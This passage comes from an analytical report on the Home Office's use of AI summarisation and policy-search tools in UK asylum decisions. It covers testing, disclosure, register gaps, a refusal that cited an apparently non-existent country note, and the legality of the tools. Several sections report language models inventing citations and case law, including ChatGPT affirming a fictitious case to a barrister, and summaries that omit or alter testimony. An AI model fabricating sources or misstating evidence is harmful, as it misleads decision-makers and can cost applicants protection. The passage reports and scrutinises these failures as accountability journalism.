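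The Open Rights Group expects AI and time targets to lead to more appeals. Its article on the costs of AI in asylum decisions calls these extra appeals "failure demand", a management term for work an organisation causes by not getting something right the first time. The Refugee Council told Context in 2025 that earlier efforts to speed up processing had led to poor decisions and more appeals. Free Movement's *Briefing* likewise says that the emphasis on speed is reducing accuracy. These criticisms concern hurried decisions in general, and nobody has measured whether the AI tools add to the problem.

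If the tools do speed up initial decisions, a low rate of mistakes could cancel the time saved, because the average appeal takes more than a year. If every initial decision came five days sooner, but the tools caused one extra wrong refusal in every 73 cases, each followed by a year's wait for an appeal, the average wait would not change. The wrongly refused applicants would wait far longer than before.

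Appeals also limit how much public money a quick initial decision can save, because people waiting for an appeal can receive housing and financial support if they are destitute. In June 2026, 93,293 people were receiving asylum support, more than twice the number waiting for an initial decision.

### A comparison that would isolate the tools' effect

The Home Office could have introduced ACS in a few randomly chosen units at a time and compared them with units that did not yet have it. By April 2026 all caseworkers had the tool, which left no comparison group.

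The Home Office could still create a comparison group by withholding the summary in a random half of new cases. The same caseworkers would handle both halves, under the same targets and rules and with a similar mix of nationalities, so any difference too large to be chance would be due to the tool. Comparing cases by whether caseworkers chose to open the summary would be much less reliable, because they may open summaries mainly for long or difficult interviews.

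To tell whether the tools make decisions faster, the Home Office would need to record all the time staff spend on each case, including any time specialists spend checking the summary. If caseworkers read the transcript faster but take longer to write the decision, the pilot's measure would miss the extra writing time. Separately randomising the use of APS would show whether the two savings add up to an hour when caseworkers use both tools, which neither pilot tested.

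The trial would need around 4,400 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as 3%, assuming the hours spent on a case typically vary by about half the average. At 6,000 cases a month, the Home Office would decide enough cases for both groups in about six weeks. It could include such a trial in the updated evaluations it has promised to publish. The effect on appeals would take longer to measure, since many refused applicants would not have a hearing for at least another year.

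## What has the Home Office disclosed, and what has it withheld?

The Home Office has released the results of its specialists' checks on ACS, redacted data protection assessments and a series of answers from ministers. It has refused to release the ACS prompt, the training material for caseworkers and details of how it tests the tools. Neither tool was on the government's public register in late October 2026. Several of the contradictions the Open Rights Group alleges are minor, but the department's reasons for leaving the tools unregistered and unaudited are weak.

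### How the group and the MPs gathered the evidence

Ministers had to give on-the-record answers to the eleven written questions from Ribeiro-Addy and Denyer. The two MPs' letters received replies from Norris on 22 June and Turley on 7 August. The Open Rights Group relied on freedom of information requests, which anyone can make. A department must release the information it holds unless an exemption applies or the search would cost too much.

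When an MP asked whether anyone had independently audited the tools or planned to, Norris replied on 17 April with a list of internal measures, such as training, the feedback inbox and follow-up evaluations by the department's own analysts. He did not answer yes or no. Another MP asked about standard operating procedures and internal guidance for both tools. Norris replied that APS had no standard operating procedure, but did not say whether ACS had one or whether caseworkers had any other written guidance. In their June briefing, Alsherif and Deen list these procedures among the documents that the Home Office had not published, although by Norris's account APS had none.

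Sources count the information requests differently. The Open Rights Group cites six responses, while Illingworth counts ten requests, five of which the Home Office refused on grounds of cost. WIRED also gives ten, according to Bot Mutiny. The group probably sent ten requests and used six of the replies. Since only five requests were not refused, at least one of the six replies must be a refusal, unless the Home Office answered one request twice.

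A government department can refuse a freedom of information request if finding the information would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of staff time. It can do so without considering whether disclosure would benefit the public. These refusals often depend on how broad the request is, and the requester can submit a narrower one. The Home Office's five refusals on these grounds are therefore not good evidence that it was hiding something, but they explain some of the gaps in the Open Rights Group's findings.

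### What the department released and refused

| Material | What the Home Office has released | What it has refused or not published | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS prompt | Nothing | The whole prompt | Not specified |
| Training | The name of a general AI course and a brief description of APS training | The training material | Not specified |
| Checks on live summaries | Results for 203 summaries and the rule for failing one | The full marking form and the number of summaries ACS has produced | Not specified |
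| Pilots | The April 2025 evaluation | Further material about the evaluation | Policy formulation, confidentiality, personal information |
| Data protection assessments | Redacted copies | The redacted passages | Not specified |
| Equality assessments | Nothing | The assessments for both tools | Ministers said in April 2026 that officials were updating them |

Neither the Open Rights Group, in its summary, nor Illingworth says which five requests the department refused on cost grounds. Cost is an unlikely reason for withholding the prompt, which is probably a short text that the developers have to hand. The Home Office could argue that publishing it would help people manipulate the tool, for example by giving answers designed to steer the summary. But an applicant would have to do this in a live interview, often through an interpreter, so the risk seems small. The department refused to release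 the prompt in response to a 2025 request, before ACS went live, and may have rewritten it since.

The reasons are clearer for the pilot material, which the ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold in June 2026. The exemption for policy formulation gives officials room to develop a policy before ministers settle it, so the exemption is harder to justify once every caseworker has the tool. The Commissioner normally judges a refusal by the circumstances at the time, which may have been before April 2026. A new request for the same material might therefore be more likely to succeed, except for anything an outside body supplied in confidence.

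A data protection impact assessment sets out how an organisation will use personal data, the risks involved and how it will reduce them. In April 2026 ministers had not decided whether to publish the assessments for ACS and APS. By October the Open Rights Group had redacted copies. The Home Office has been less open about other systems. In December 2025 the ICO allowed it to withhold all the assessments for Strategic Facial Matching, a facial recognition project, again because they related to the formulation of policy.

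The Home Office's record is worse on equality impact assessments, which cover a policy's effects on groups such as women or disabled people. Computing reported that the department refused to give one to Foxglove in 2025. On 20 April 2026, Mike Tapp, a junior Home Office minister, told Parliament that officials were updating the assessments following the pilots and that the department intended to publish them once ACS was fully in use. This was 16 months after the pilots ended in December 2024, and a week before the department gave ACS to every caseworker. It had still not published the assessments when Illingworth wrote about the tools on 23 October.

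The Home Office confirmed in a freedom of information response that it had not told applicants about ACS during the pilot, and Turley confirmed in August that it still does not specifically tell them when it uses AI. Norris said in April that the department does not release details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that this "has not changed with the incorporation of AI elements". Before ACS, however, those processes did not include a machine-written account of the applicant's own testimony.

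### Do the department's statements contradict one another?

The Open Rights Group writes that ministers' letters and freedom of information responses conflict on caseworkers' training, the tools' maturity and the Home Office's testing. The table compares statements on these subjects, mostly from ministers' answers to Parliament.

| Subject | One statement | Another statement | Is the conflict real? |
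|---|---|---|---|
| Use of ACS before the rollout | ACS is one of two tools "in use" (20 April) | ACS "has not yet been rolled out operationally" (same answer) | Not if only a few people were using it |
| Launch of ACS | ACS "has not yet been operationalised" (28 April) | ACS became operational on 27 April (also 28 April) | Yes, but probably a drafting mistake |
| Maturity | Every caseworker has both tools | The tools are "still in early deployment and iteration" | Not for ACS, but doubtful for APS |
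| Testing of APS | Specialist testing "continues" (April) | Testing has stopped (August) | Not if it stopped between the two dates |
| Training | Caseworkers received "comprehensive training" on APS (April) | APS has no standard operating procedure (same answer) | No, but it raises doubts about what they learned |

The clearest contradiction is between two answers Norris gave on 28 April. In one, he told an MP that ACS was not yet operational. In the other, he said it had become operational "as of today 27/04". The date suggests that officials drafted the answers at different times and nobody updated the older one. It is a careless mistake about an important launch, but it would not mislead anyone for long.

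In November 2025, Norris described ACS as being at an advanced stage of development, and in March said it was "awaiting operationalisation". On 21 April, however, Norris said it was still in development and testing. Six days later it went live for all caseworkers. These statements could all be true, since developers often keep testing until the day of a launch, but they don't show what the last tests found or whether a poor result could still have delayed the rollout.

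The department also gave the tools' early stage as its reason for not having an independent audit. This is hard to accept for APS, which all caseworkers had been using since July 2025. It is a fairer description of ACS, and an auditor's results could go out of date if the developers soon changed the prompt. But the department could ask the auditor to test one fixed version and repeat the test after any major change. There is also a reason to audit a tool in its early stages, because its mistakes are most likely to come to light then.

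Ministers sometimes used "testing" to mean different things. Norris told Parliament that both tools had undergone "user acceptance testing", in which the people who will use a piece of software try it and confirm that it does what they need. A caseworker could reasonably accept ACS because it is easy to use and produces readable summaries, without checking whether those summaries are complete. Specialists who mark the summaries are testing whether they are accurate and complete. A department could therefore truthfully write in one reply that it had tested a tool and in another that it had no test results on accuracy.

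The statements about training are harder to assess because the Open Rights Group does not quote the conflicting versions in its summary. Norris said in April that everyone in the department had to complete a general course called "AI for all" in 2025, and that caseworkers also received training on APS before it went live. These answers are consistent with each other, so any real contradiction must be between them and the letters or the freedom of information responses.

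Norris described no training on ACS, even on 28 April, when caseworkers already had it. The statement that all caseworkers received training before APS went live cannot cover those who joined after July 2025. At the turnover rate the chief inspector found, they could easily be a quarter of all caseworkers by April 2026. New starters may learn to use the tools during their induction, but ministers have not said so.

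### The AI Playbook

The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for departments that use AI. These include that officials should understand what AI can't do, use it lawfully, keep meaningful human control at the right stages, choose the right tool for the job, be open about their work and have proper checks. According to The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, barristers concluded in the Open Rights Group's legal opinion that the Home Office had not met the Playbook's standards, including on openness with the public and on considering alternatives before turning to AI. In the opinion, they also criticise the lack of transparency about how the department benchmarks the tools.

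An MP asked whether the department had used the Playbook for its asylum tools. Norris answered on 20 April 2026 that it follows government guidance "for all AI development", but that the asylum pilots "predated the AI Playbook". The second pilot did end about two months before the Playbook came out, but that explains only the pilots. The Home Office gave APS to all caseworkers about five months after publication, and ACS 14 months after, so it had time to go through the principles before either rollout.

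The pilots were also subject to similar guidance. The Playbook grew out of the government's Generative AI Framework, which had ten very similar principles and dates from January 2024, four months before the first ACS pilot began.

Alsherif and Deen write that the Home Office "confirmed it did not follow" the Playbook's principles, but Norris did not concede that much. The Open Rights Group also goes too far in finding that there has been "no effort" to bring the tools into line with the Playbook, because the department keeps a log of the questions caseworkers put to APS, requires staff to take an AI course and forbids them to decide a claim with either tool alone. These measures fit the Playbook's principles, even if officials adopted them for other reasons. But the department hasn't produced any account of how it applied the principles to these two tools.

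### The missing register entries

Public bodies use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to describe their algorithmic tools in a common format, and the government publishes the records in an online register. Each record briefly describes a tool in plain English, then gives details such as who is responsible for it, why they use it, what data it processes, how people oversee it and what the risks are. The standard applies to tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the government blog Data in government, gives the example of a tool that helps officials assess who is eligible for benefits. A tool that summarises an asylum interview for the person deciding the claim is similar.

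The technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that all government departments have had to comply with the standard since February 2024 (Murray 2025, in *Public Sector*). On 23 October 2026 Illingworth reported that the Home Office had a single entry on the register, about visitor visas. The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate had all registered tools that summarise documents, so registering such tools is evidently manageable.

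According to Illingworth, the Home Office says it began developing the tools before the standard became mandatory, and that the records "are being completed retrospectively". This is plausible for ACS, whose pilot started only three months after February 2024, but less obviously so for APS, whose pilot started in October. In either case, it explains only an initial delay. By late October 2026 the department had been using APS across the asylum system for 15 months, and had written an evaluation, trained staff and answered MPs' questions about it.

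The department's promise to complete the records is also hard to reconcile with its usual defence that the tools merely save time. Neither tool deals with the public directly, so if the department accepts that the standard applies, it seems to accept that the tools significantly influence decisions. That could be true even if a caseworker makes every decision.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that people are often unaware of AI that affects their rights. An asylum lawyer who searched the register would have found nothing about either tool. Entries would have given applicants' lawyers a reason to ask about the tools much earlier, but they would not have settled the argument about accuracy, because a record need not include the prompt or the failure rate.

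Other departments also have gaps in their disclosures. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told WIRED that her team has found 11 high-risk AI systems, including ACS and APS, that are in use across government but not on the register, as Bot Mutiny reported. The true number could be higher, because the team can count only the systems it has discovered. The count also depends on what the charity considers high-risk. Part of the problem is that the standard is mandatory under government policy but hard to enforce. The Public Law Project's *Around the world in AI regulation* argues that the UK lacks strong transparency rules that people can enforce in law, and calls for a statutory duty to publish on the register.

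### The regulator's investigation and the promised evaluations

The Open Rights Group and the Public Law Project have sent their findings to the Information Commission, the regulator that replaced the Information Commissioner. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the WIRED article, the Commission is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell the group how staff use the two tools and what training they received. The investigation concerns only access to information, so the Commission could order the department to release the training material without deciding whether ACS is accurate or lawful.

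The earlier decisions in the Home Office's favour are a poor guide to the outcome, because both concerned the exemption for policy formulation. The department would find it difficult to argue that a course caseworkers have already taken is policy still under development. If it refused the request on cost, the Commission would mainly consider whether the department's estimate was reasonable and whether it had helped the group narrow the request.

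In April Norris told Parliament that Home Office analysts planned follow-up evaluations "in due course", without promising to publish them. By October the department was promising to publish them, but its spokesperson gave no date. None appears to have come out by early December, which leaves the Home Office's evaluation of the 2024 pilots as the only published one.

### Is "incompetence" a fair description?

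The October report is subtitled *Errors, Inaccuracies and Home Office Incompetence*. In its summary, the group argues that the department rolled out the tools "without proper testing, quality assurance and training", and calls this careless.

The charge is best supported on quality assurance and record-keeping. The Home Office launched ACS while it was still working out how to monitor it. It failed to meet a transparency requirement that other public bodies have met, gave Parliament two incompatible answers on the same day, and was still revising equality assessments more than a year after the pilots. The Electronic Immigration Network reported that inspectors had found similar weaknesses in asylum casework before ACS, including compressed training, limited quality assurance and no effective way of learning lessons.

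The group's case is weaker on testing. The department ran pilots with comparison groups, had specialists read every summary and published an embarrassing failure rate. The pilots had serious flaws, and monitoring since then has been thin, but many organisations introduce AI tools with less preparation. Officials chose to withhold information, so the refusals aren't evidence of incompetence either. In the case about the pilot material, the regulator agreed that they were entitled to withhold it.

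The group has not seen the training material, so it cannot know whether the training was poor. Suspicion is reasonable when a department calls its training comprehensive and then refuses to show it to anyone, but the course could still be good. If the Information Commission orders the Home Office to release the material, one of the first things to check will be whether it teaches caseworkers to look for omissions in a summary.

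## Has an invented document already led to a refusal?

Yes, the Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child by citing a country policy and information note that appears never to have existed. An Upper Tribunal judge who ruled on the case on 14 July 2026 suspected that the reference came from AI but did not find that it had, and nobody else has established this. Nothing published so far connects ACS or APS with the refusal letter, and the caseworker almost certainly wrote it before ACS went live.

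### The claim and the missing note

The woman says she fled Morocco after a forced marriage as a child, rape and serious violence. She fears that her husband, whom she describes as a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned. Because she fears a private person rather than the state, her claim depends heavily on whether the Moroccan authorities would protect her.

The Home Office decided that women in her position had sufficient protection in Morocco. According to The Law Platform, a legal news site, the refusal letter cited a CPIN on Morocco dated July 2021 as evidence. Betty de G. reported in *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026), an article on the Moroccan news site Bladi.net, that the first judge relied on the same note before dismissing her appeal. Both accounts draw on a report in The Guardian, so they do not independently confirm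 each other.

The note should have been easy to check, because the Home Office publishes its CPINs. According to the Home Office's *CPIN Purpose methodology and use*, their main users are caseworkers and presenting officers, who argue the department's side at appeals. The caseworker, any presenting officer at the hearing and the first judge could each have looked for the note in a few minutes.

The problem emerged only when the case reached the Upper Tribunal. The judge could not find the note in public records, and the Home Office team that writes CPINs could not confirm ever having written it. The judge concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed".

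When asked about the note, the Home Office first referred to an archive that did not contain it. It later produced a different document, an unpublished internal Country Information Note that it had not disclosed during the case. In it, officials did not go as far as calling Morocco generally safe for women at risk of forced marriage or domestic violence. They described child marriage as widespread and noted that Moroccan law does not explicitly criminalise marital rape.

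A caseworker might have read the internal note and cited it under the wrong name, but that would not justify the refusal, because the note did not support the letter's conclusion. The note would have helped the woman's case, and she had no chance to use it. It does not prove her claim, since a caseworker would still have to decide whether to believe her and whether the authorities would protect her from this particular man.

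### What the judge found and what the judge suspected

The judge likened the use of the missing note to reliance on "bogus evidence" and found a serious procedural irregularity. That finding does not depend on whether AI produced the reference, because either way the woman could not read or challenge a document that did not exist.

The judge was more cautious about whether AI was involved. According to The Law Platform, the judge wrote that the references "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence" and might be a hallucination, which would be "an extremely serious failing". Betty de G. reports that the judge also made clear that this was not yet proven.

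The suspicion is reasonable, because language models often invent references with plausible titles and dates. But a person can produce an equally plausible reference by misremembering a document, or by copying a paragraph from an old letter without checking it.

The Open Rights Group was less cautious in a social media post that appears to be about the case, stating as fact that "AI hallucinated a document that led to an asylum application being denied". The group could have made nearly the same point accurately by writing that the Home Office had relied on a document that did not exist, and that a judge suspected AI.

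The Home Office has not publicly explained where the reference came from. Its spokesperson did not address the judge's remarks about AI, but said that the government was increasing removals and that staff assess every application individually using the latest available evidence. That last claim is hard to reconcile with a refusal letter that cited a non-existent note when the department had a real one that it did not share.

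In late July the woman's appeal was still before the Upper Tribunal. The ruling on procedure does not give her or her child asylum, and they could still lose.

### Could ACS or APS have produced the reference?

The answer depends partly on when the caseworker wrote the letter, and neither account of the case gives a date. A letter that cites a note dated July 2021 presumably dates from that month or later. The rollout dates then give these possibilities:

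| Date of the letter | AI tools the caseworker could have had |
|---|---|
| July 2021 to November 2022 | Neither ACS nor APS, and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT |
| December 2022 to April 2024 | Neither ACS nor APS, but public chatbots existed |
| May to December 2024 | ACS or APS, if the caseworker was in one of the pilots |
| January to June 2025 | Possibly APS, depending on when it reached the caseworker's unit |
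| July 2025 to 26 April 2026 | APS |
| 27 April 2026 onwards | Both |

The scenario in the last row is very unlikely. ACS went live only 11 weeks before the ruling, and in that time the Home Office would have had to refuse the claim, the first judge to hear and dismiss the appeal, and the Upper Tribunal to take up the case. The average appeal takes more than a year, so the letter probably dates from mid-2025 or earlier, quite possibly before APS had reached every caseworker.

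The reference is more likely to have come from APS than from ACS, which works only from interview transcripts. If APS follows the usual design, its references should come from real documents, but a model can still add a false one, particularly when the search finds nothing useful.

A general chatbot could also have produced the reference. Tuckett's inspectors found that some staff had already misused such tools in decision letters. Unlike APS, a general chatbot can draft a whole letter, and it may have no access to the Home Office's documents. If AI was responsible, a general chatbot seems the most likely source, but there is no evidence that this caseworker used one.

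The Home Office may be able to check whether APS was involved, because it logs the questions caseworkers ask the tool. If the caseworker had APS at the time, officials could look for a question about Morocco shortly before the letter's date.

They could also check other letters for the same problem. A simple program could compare every CPIN cited in recent refusals with those the department has published. This would catch invented notes whatever their origin, but not real notes that a caseworker had misdescribed.

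An invented source inside a genuine CPIN would be harder to catch. Staff used AI to help develop the Home Office's May 2026 *Country policy and information note* on unaccompanied children in Afghanistan. If the human editor missed a false source, anyone who searched for the note would find that it exists and might not check its sources. There is no evidence that this has happened.

### The standard for lawyers

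The Upper Tribunal already had firm rules about invented references, because lawyers had been citing court cases that did not exist. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) writes that he knew of only two or three British incidents in February 2025. By late October 2026 his collection had 100 entries, 16 of them from the Upper Tribunal. About 64 involved people or companies without a lawyer, and 18 involved lawyers or law firms. The collection includes suspected and disputed cases, so it cannot show how often AI was the cause.

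In the Upper Tribunal's *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025), a barrister cited a Court of Appeal case called Y (China). No such case exists, and the reference number belonged to a case about an Iraqi. When the judges asked for the relevant paragraph, he suggested two other cases, neither of which helped. They gave him a copy of the High Court's guidance on false citations and the lunch break to reconsider. He asked ChatGPT during the break, then insisted that Y (China) was real.

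Four days later he wrote that he had meant to cite the Iraqi case all along. He admitted the truth only at a further hearing in July 2025. The tribunal referred him to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers. It did not refer him to the police or begin contempt proceedings, because it accepted that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases.

The judges thought the invented case might have persuaded a First-tier judge to let the appeal go ahead. As in the Moroccan woman's case, a false reference had apparently influenced a judge before anyone checked it, but here it helped the applicant.

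Judge Mark Blundell found that a barrister for two Honduran sisters seeking asylum had used AI to help draft the grounds of appeal, and that some of the cases cited were "entirely fictitious", according to Szaniszlo's *Judge finds barrister relied on ‘entirely fictitious’ AI-generated cases*.

The Upper Tribunal set out its standard most fully in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which it decided in November 2025. "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, not the country. The judgment covers two unrelated incidents.

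In one, an immigration adviser had cited an invented case under the reference number of a case about equal pay. He first denied "unequivocally" that he had used a model such as ChatGPT. After checking his browsing history, he concluded that AI was the only explanation left, and guessed that he had accidentally clicked on Google's AI search mode. The judges tried Google's AI themselves and got several different lists of the judges who had supposedly decided the invented case when they reworded the question slightly.

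The adviser's mistake is relevant to the Moroccan case because people may use AI without realising it. Even if the caseworker who wrote the refusal letter sincerely denied using it, they could be mistaken.

In the other incident, a solicitor filed grounds that cited four authorities incorrectly. His brother, a junior employee, had drafted the document. The tribunal referred the solicitor to his regulator for failing to supervise the work. The judges wrote that it was "really neither here nor there" whether a trainee or ChatGPT had put in the errors, because the responsible lawyer had to check the document. They added that a supervisor who misses a junior's false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work.

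The tribunal has also changed its claim form for judicial review. Lawyers must now sign a statement that every authority they cite exists, can be found from the reference, and supports the point they cite it for. A lawyer who signs this and cites a false case should ordinarily expect a referral to their regulator.

The July 2021 note fails these tests because it apparently does not exist. If the caseworker meant the internal note, the reference still fails, because readers could not find that document and it did not support the conclusion. The solicitor had made a similar excuse, that real cases supported his brother's arguments even though the references were wrong. The judges rejected it because a wrong reference sends a judge on a "fool's errand" to find the source.

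The tribunal cannot simply apply these rules to caseworkers. Its referrals concern lawyers and regulated immigration advisers, and caseworkers have no professional regulator to whom a judge could refer them. The new statement also covers legal authorities, not evidence about a country. A lawyer who cites an invented source for an asylum seeker may lose their career, but neither account of the Moroccan case mentions any consequence for the officials responsible for the refusal.

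The Home Office could adopt the same standard voluntarily. Caseworkers could confirm in each refusal letter that they had opened every country document they cited and that it supported their conclusion. This would probably add only a few minutes to most letters, and managers would be responsible for giving caseworkers that time.

### A "phantom" quotation in Canada

A Canadian court dealt with a similar mistake in November 2026, again without finding that AI was to blame. Mach (2026) reported in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* that the case, *Horvath v. Canada*, concerned a 37-year-old man who had received refugee protection in 2016. The Canadian government later learned that a Hungarian court had convicted him of harassing his former partner. He said he had known nothing about the Hungarian case and that the police force he used to work for there had made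 up the charges in retaliation.

In 2024 the Refugee Protection Division, part of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, took away a man's refugee status. Under the Refugee Convention, a person who commits a "serious non-political crime" before arriving cannot be a refugee, so the division had to decide whether harassment was serious enough. It quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it was, but the quotation does not appear in any of the court's rulings.

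On 3 November, Judge Angus Grant sent the case back for a new decision. He would not have been troubled by a missing reference to a real case or an accurate paraphrase without a reference, but the division had quoted what seemed to be a "phantom" decision on the pivotal question. The error in the letter to the Moroccan woman was similarly serious, because the missing note answered the question of whether she would have protection.

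Grant called the quotation's origin "completely unclear", and neither side raised AI during the case. Peter Ivanyi, the man's lawyer, told Mach that he did not think AI was involved. He suspected that the adjudicator had been careless and had misunderstood some of the many cases the government had supplied. Ivanyi had no obvious reason to protect the adjudicator, who had ruled against his client. The board says it directs its members not to use AI when deciding cases or writing decisions, but that is weak evidence that the adjudicator didn't use it, since some Home Office staff broke a similar rule.

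## Is it lawful to use the tools in this way?

No court has ruled on whether the Home Office's use of ACS and APS is lawful. The strongest argument against it is that it is unfair, because the department does not tell applicants that a language model has summarised their interview or show them the summary. Three barristers called the failure to tell them "likely to be unlawful" in a legal opinion that the Open Rights Group published in March 2026. Their other arguments depend mostly on facts the Home Office has not published, or on what a caseworker did in a particular case.

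### The opinion and the government's position

The Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, commissioned a legal opinion from the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. A legal opinion is advice on how barristers expect a court to apply the law, and it isn't binding. Nobody argued the Home Office's side. The barristers worked from published documents and finished the opinion on 22 February 2026, two months before ACS went live. They are fairly careful about how much they claim. The only current practice they call "likely to be unlawful" is the failure to inform applicants. Elsewhere they mostly write of a "significant risk", or describe what would be unlawful if certain facts were true.

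The Open Rights Group has described the barristers' conclusions more loosely than the barristers did. It headed its press release *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, although the first sentence limits the claim to the failure to inform applicants. In June, Alsherif and Deen wrote that the barristers had found the tools themselves "likely unlawful". In October, the group said the barristers had found the failure to follow the AI Playbook likely to be unlawful, but the barristers doubt that the department has a legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole. Alsherif also used the opinion to call for an immediate ban, which the barristers do not recommend.

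The government's position is scattered across ministers' answers and replies to information requests. Ministers say the tools only assist caseworkers, who make every decision. According to Illingworth, Turley wrote in August that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claim. The department had earlier explained, in reply to an information request, that it doesn't tell them because ACS is an extra aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. Norris told Parliament in April that the department had carried out "comprehensive" equality assessments before the pilots.

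In the same answer, Norris said the Home Office does not use AI to transcribe interviews or for "other components of the asylum decision making process". Every caseworker already had APS by then, so his statement is true only if consulting the tools is not part of making a decision. Much of the legal argument is about whether consulting them is part of the decision.

### Fairness to an applicant who never sees the summary

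Public bodies have to act fairly under the common law, the law that judges develop case by case. How much fairness requires depends on what is at stake. The barristers rely on several judgments about people who could not respond properly because an official body had kept something from them or had not heard them:

- In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell prisoners serving mandatory life sentences the gist of the judges' advice on how long they should serve, so that they could respond to it.
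- In *Eisai* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that NICE, which advises the health service on which drugs to fund, had acted unfairly by giving a drug company only a read-only version of its economic model. The company could not test the model by changing its assumptions.
- In *Osborn* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the Parole Board must give prisoners an oral hearing whenever fairness requires one, and not only when a hearing is likely to change the result.

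The barristers conclude from these and similar cases that asylum applicants have a right to know that AI is being used in their claim and how, and to receive what it writes. They think this applies most strongly to ACS, because it summarises sensitive information that the applicant is well placed to correct. If the shopkeeper in the invented interview had received the summary before the decision, he or she could have pointed out that it left out the car.

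The Home Office could reasonably respond that officials have always made working notes, and that caseworkers aren't expected to send applicants the notes they write on a transcript. An applicant can already correct the transcript, receives written reasons for a refusal, and can usually appeal to a judge who hears the case afresh. In *Doody*, Lord Mustill said that fairness may require a chance to respond before a decision, after it, or both, so the department could argue that an appeal is enough.

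This answer works better for false statements than for omissions. If a caseworker held "March" against the shopkeeper, they should ask about the discrepancy, and the refusal letter should mention it. But a caseworker who never considered the car will not ask about it or mention it in the letter. The comparison with working notes is also imperfect, because a caseworker's own notes record what they noticed while reading, whereas an ACS summary may be the first account of the claim they see.

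A court could also accept only part of the barristers' conclusion. The judgments they cite are mostly about material that an official body withheld, so they give stronger support to a right to see the summary than to a right to know what kind of software wrote it. The barristers cite no judgment that establishes a right to be told that AI was used, and they expect the question to reach the courts. They also quote a 2016 judgment, *Justice for Health*, for the principle that public bodies must be transparent, but the junior doctors who brought that case lost.

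The argument is weaker for APS because anyone can read the published CPINs and challenge them. It would be stronger if an APS answer differed from the CPIN and the caseworker relied on it. In *Karanakaran* (2000), a Court of Appeal judgment on how to weigh evidence in asylum claims, Lord Justice Sedley said that decision-makers must disclose any of their own specialist knowledge that they use. A court might also require them to disclose an unsupported APS answer that they use.

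### Mistakes of fact and overlooked evidence

A decision can be unlawful because it rests on a mistake of fact. The Court of Appeal established this as a separate ground in *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), a case about two asylum seekers, and set four conditions. Suppose ACS changed the shopkeeper's "spring" to "March" and the caseworker refused the claim partly because the shopkeeper had said "April" at screening:

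| Condition in *E* | The shopkeeper's case |
|---|---|
| There was a mistake about an existing fact | The shopkeeper never said "March" |
| The true fact is uncontentious and can be verified | The transcript and recording show it |
| The applicant and their advisers did not cause the mistake | They never saw the summary |
| The mistake played a material part in the reasoning | The refusal letter would have to show this |

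The barristers argue, probably rightly, that there is a significant risk of decisions like this, because 9% of pilot summaries were faulty and the summaries did not include references to the transcript. But an applicant could use this ground only against an individual refusal. It would not make the use of ACS unlawful in general. The failure rate also does not prove that any particular refusal was wrong, since the caseworker may have found the right answer in the transcript.

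Omissions fit better under another rule, which requires officials to consider everything relevant. In *Karanakaran*, the Court of Appeal held that decision-makers must weigh all the material evidence and may not discard a point just because it is less likely than not to be true. In *Bugdaycay* (1987), the House of Lords overturned a decision to send a Ugandan man to Kenya because the Home Secretary had not properly considered evidence that Kenya was returning refugees to Uganda. The judges said courts must examine such decisions especially rigorously because a person's life may be at risk.

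The barristers write that it is not enough for an AI tool to have taken a fact into account if the caseworker has not. They accept that no problem arises when the caseworker properly considers the whole transcript and the country documents. The duty to read everything is therefore important in law as well as in practice.

This part of the opinion has become somewhat less persuasive. The barristers found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material, although the response they quote about not informing applicants mentions a requirement to review the full transcript. A month after the opinion came out, Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence. The argument is now mainly about whether caseworkers follow that rule and whether the department checks that they do.

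### Human rights law

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception. In *Chahal* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the UK could not deport a Sikh activist to India, where he faced a real risk of such treatment, even if he was a threat to national security. A state must also assess the risk independently and rigorously before it removes anyone. In *M.S.S. v Belgium and Greece* (2011), the court found that Greece had breached the Convention because its asylum procedure put an Afghan man at risk of removal without a serious examination of his claim.

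The barristers say that letting AI decide claims would breach Article 3, but that using AI within the process need not do so if there are proper safeguards and human review. They think a practice would be unlikely to comply if it created a risk that caseworkers would overlook important facts and if the safeguards, including appeals, did not deal with that risk.

This would be hard to prove against the tools as a whole. The failings in the Greek system were far more serious than a faulty summary that a caseworker is supposed to check. The barristers cite *Munjaz* (2005), in which the House of Lords considered when a policy exposes people to a significant risk of ill-treatment, but upheld the hospital policy in that case. They also cite *A* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a policy is not unlawful merely because some officials might apply it unlawfully. The Home Office would point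 out that its policy tells caseworkers to read the transcript.

Johari makes a broader argument, based on the Refugee Convention's ban on returning refugees to danger. Johari reasons that a state can respect this ban only if it can identify who needs protection, which requires an accurate record that applicants can correct. Johari also argues that the right to appeal is "substantively void" if neither the applicant nor their lawyer knows that a summary exists. This overstates the problem in the UK, where the tribunal hears the applicant and can read the transcript, so a judge can reach the right result without knowing about the summary. Johari's argument is stronger for applicants who have no right of appeal.

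Johari also describes the EU's AI Act, which is more specific. It classes AI that helps officials examine asylum claims as high-risk, and requires risk management, suitable training data and human oversight. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. They do not bind the Home Office, and the UK has no equivalent statute, so the barristers have to base their case on more general duties.

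### The duty to find out whether the tools work

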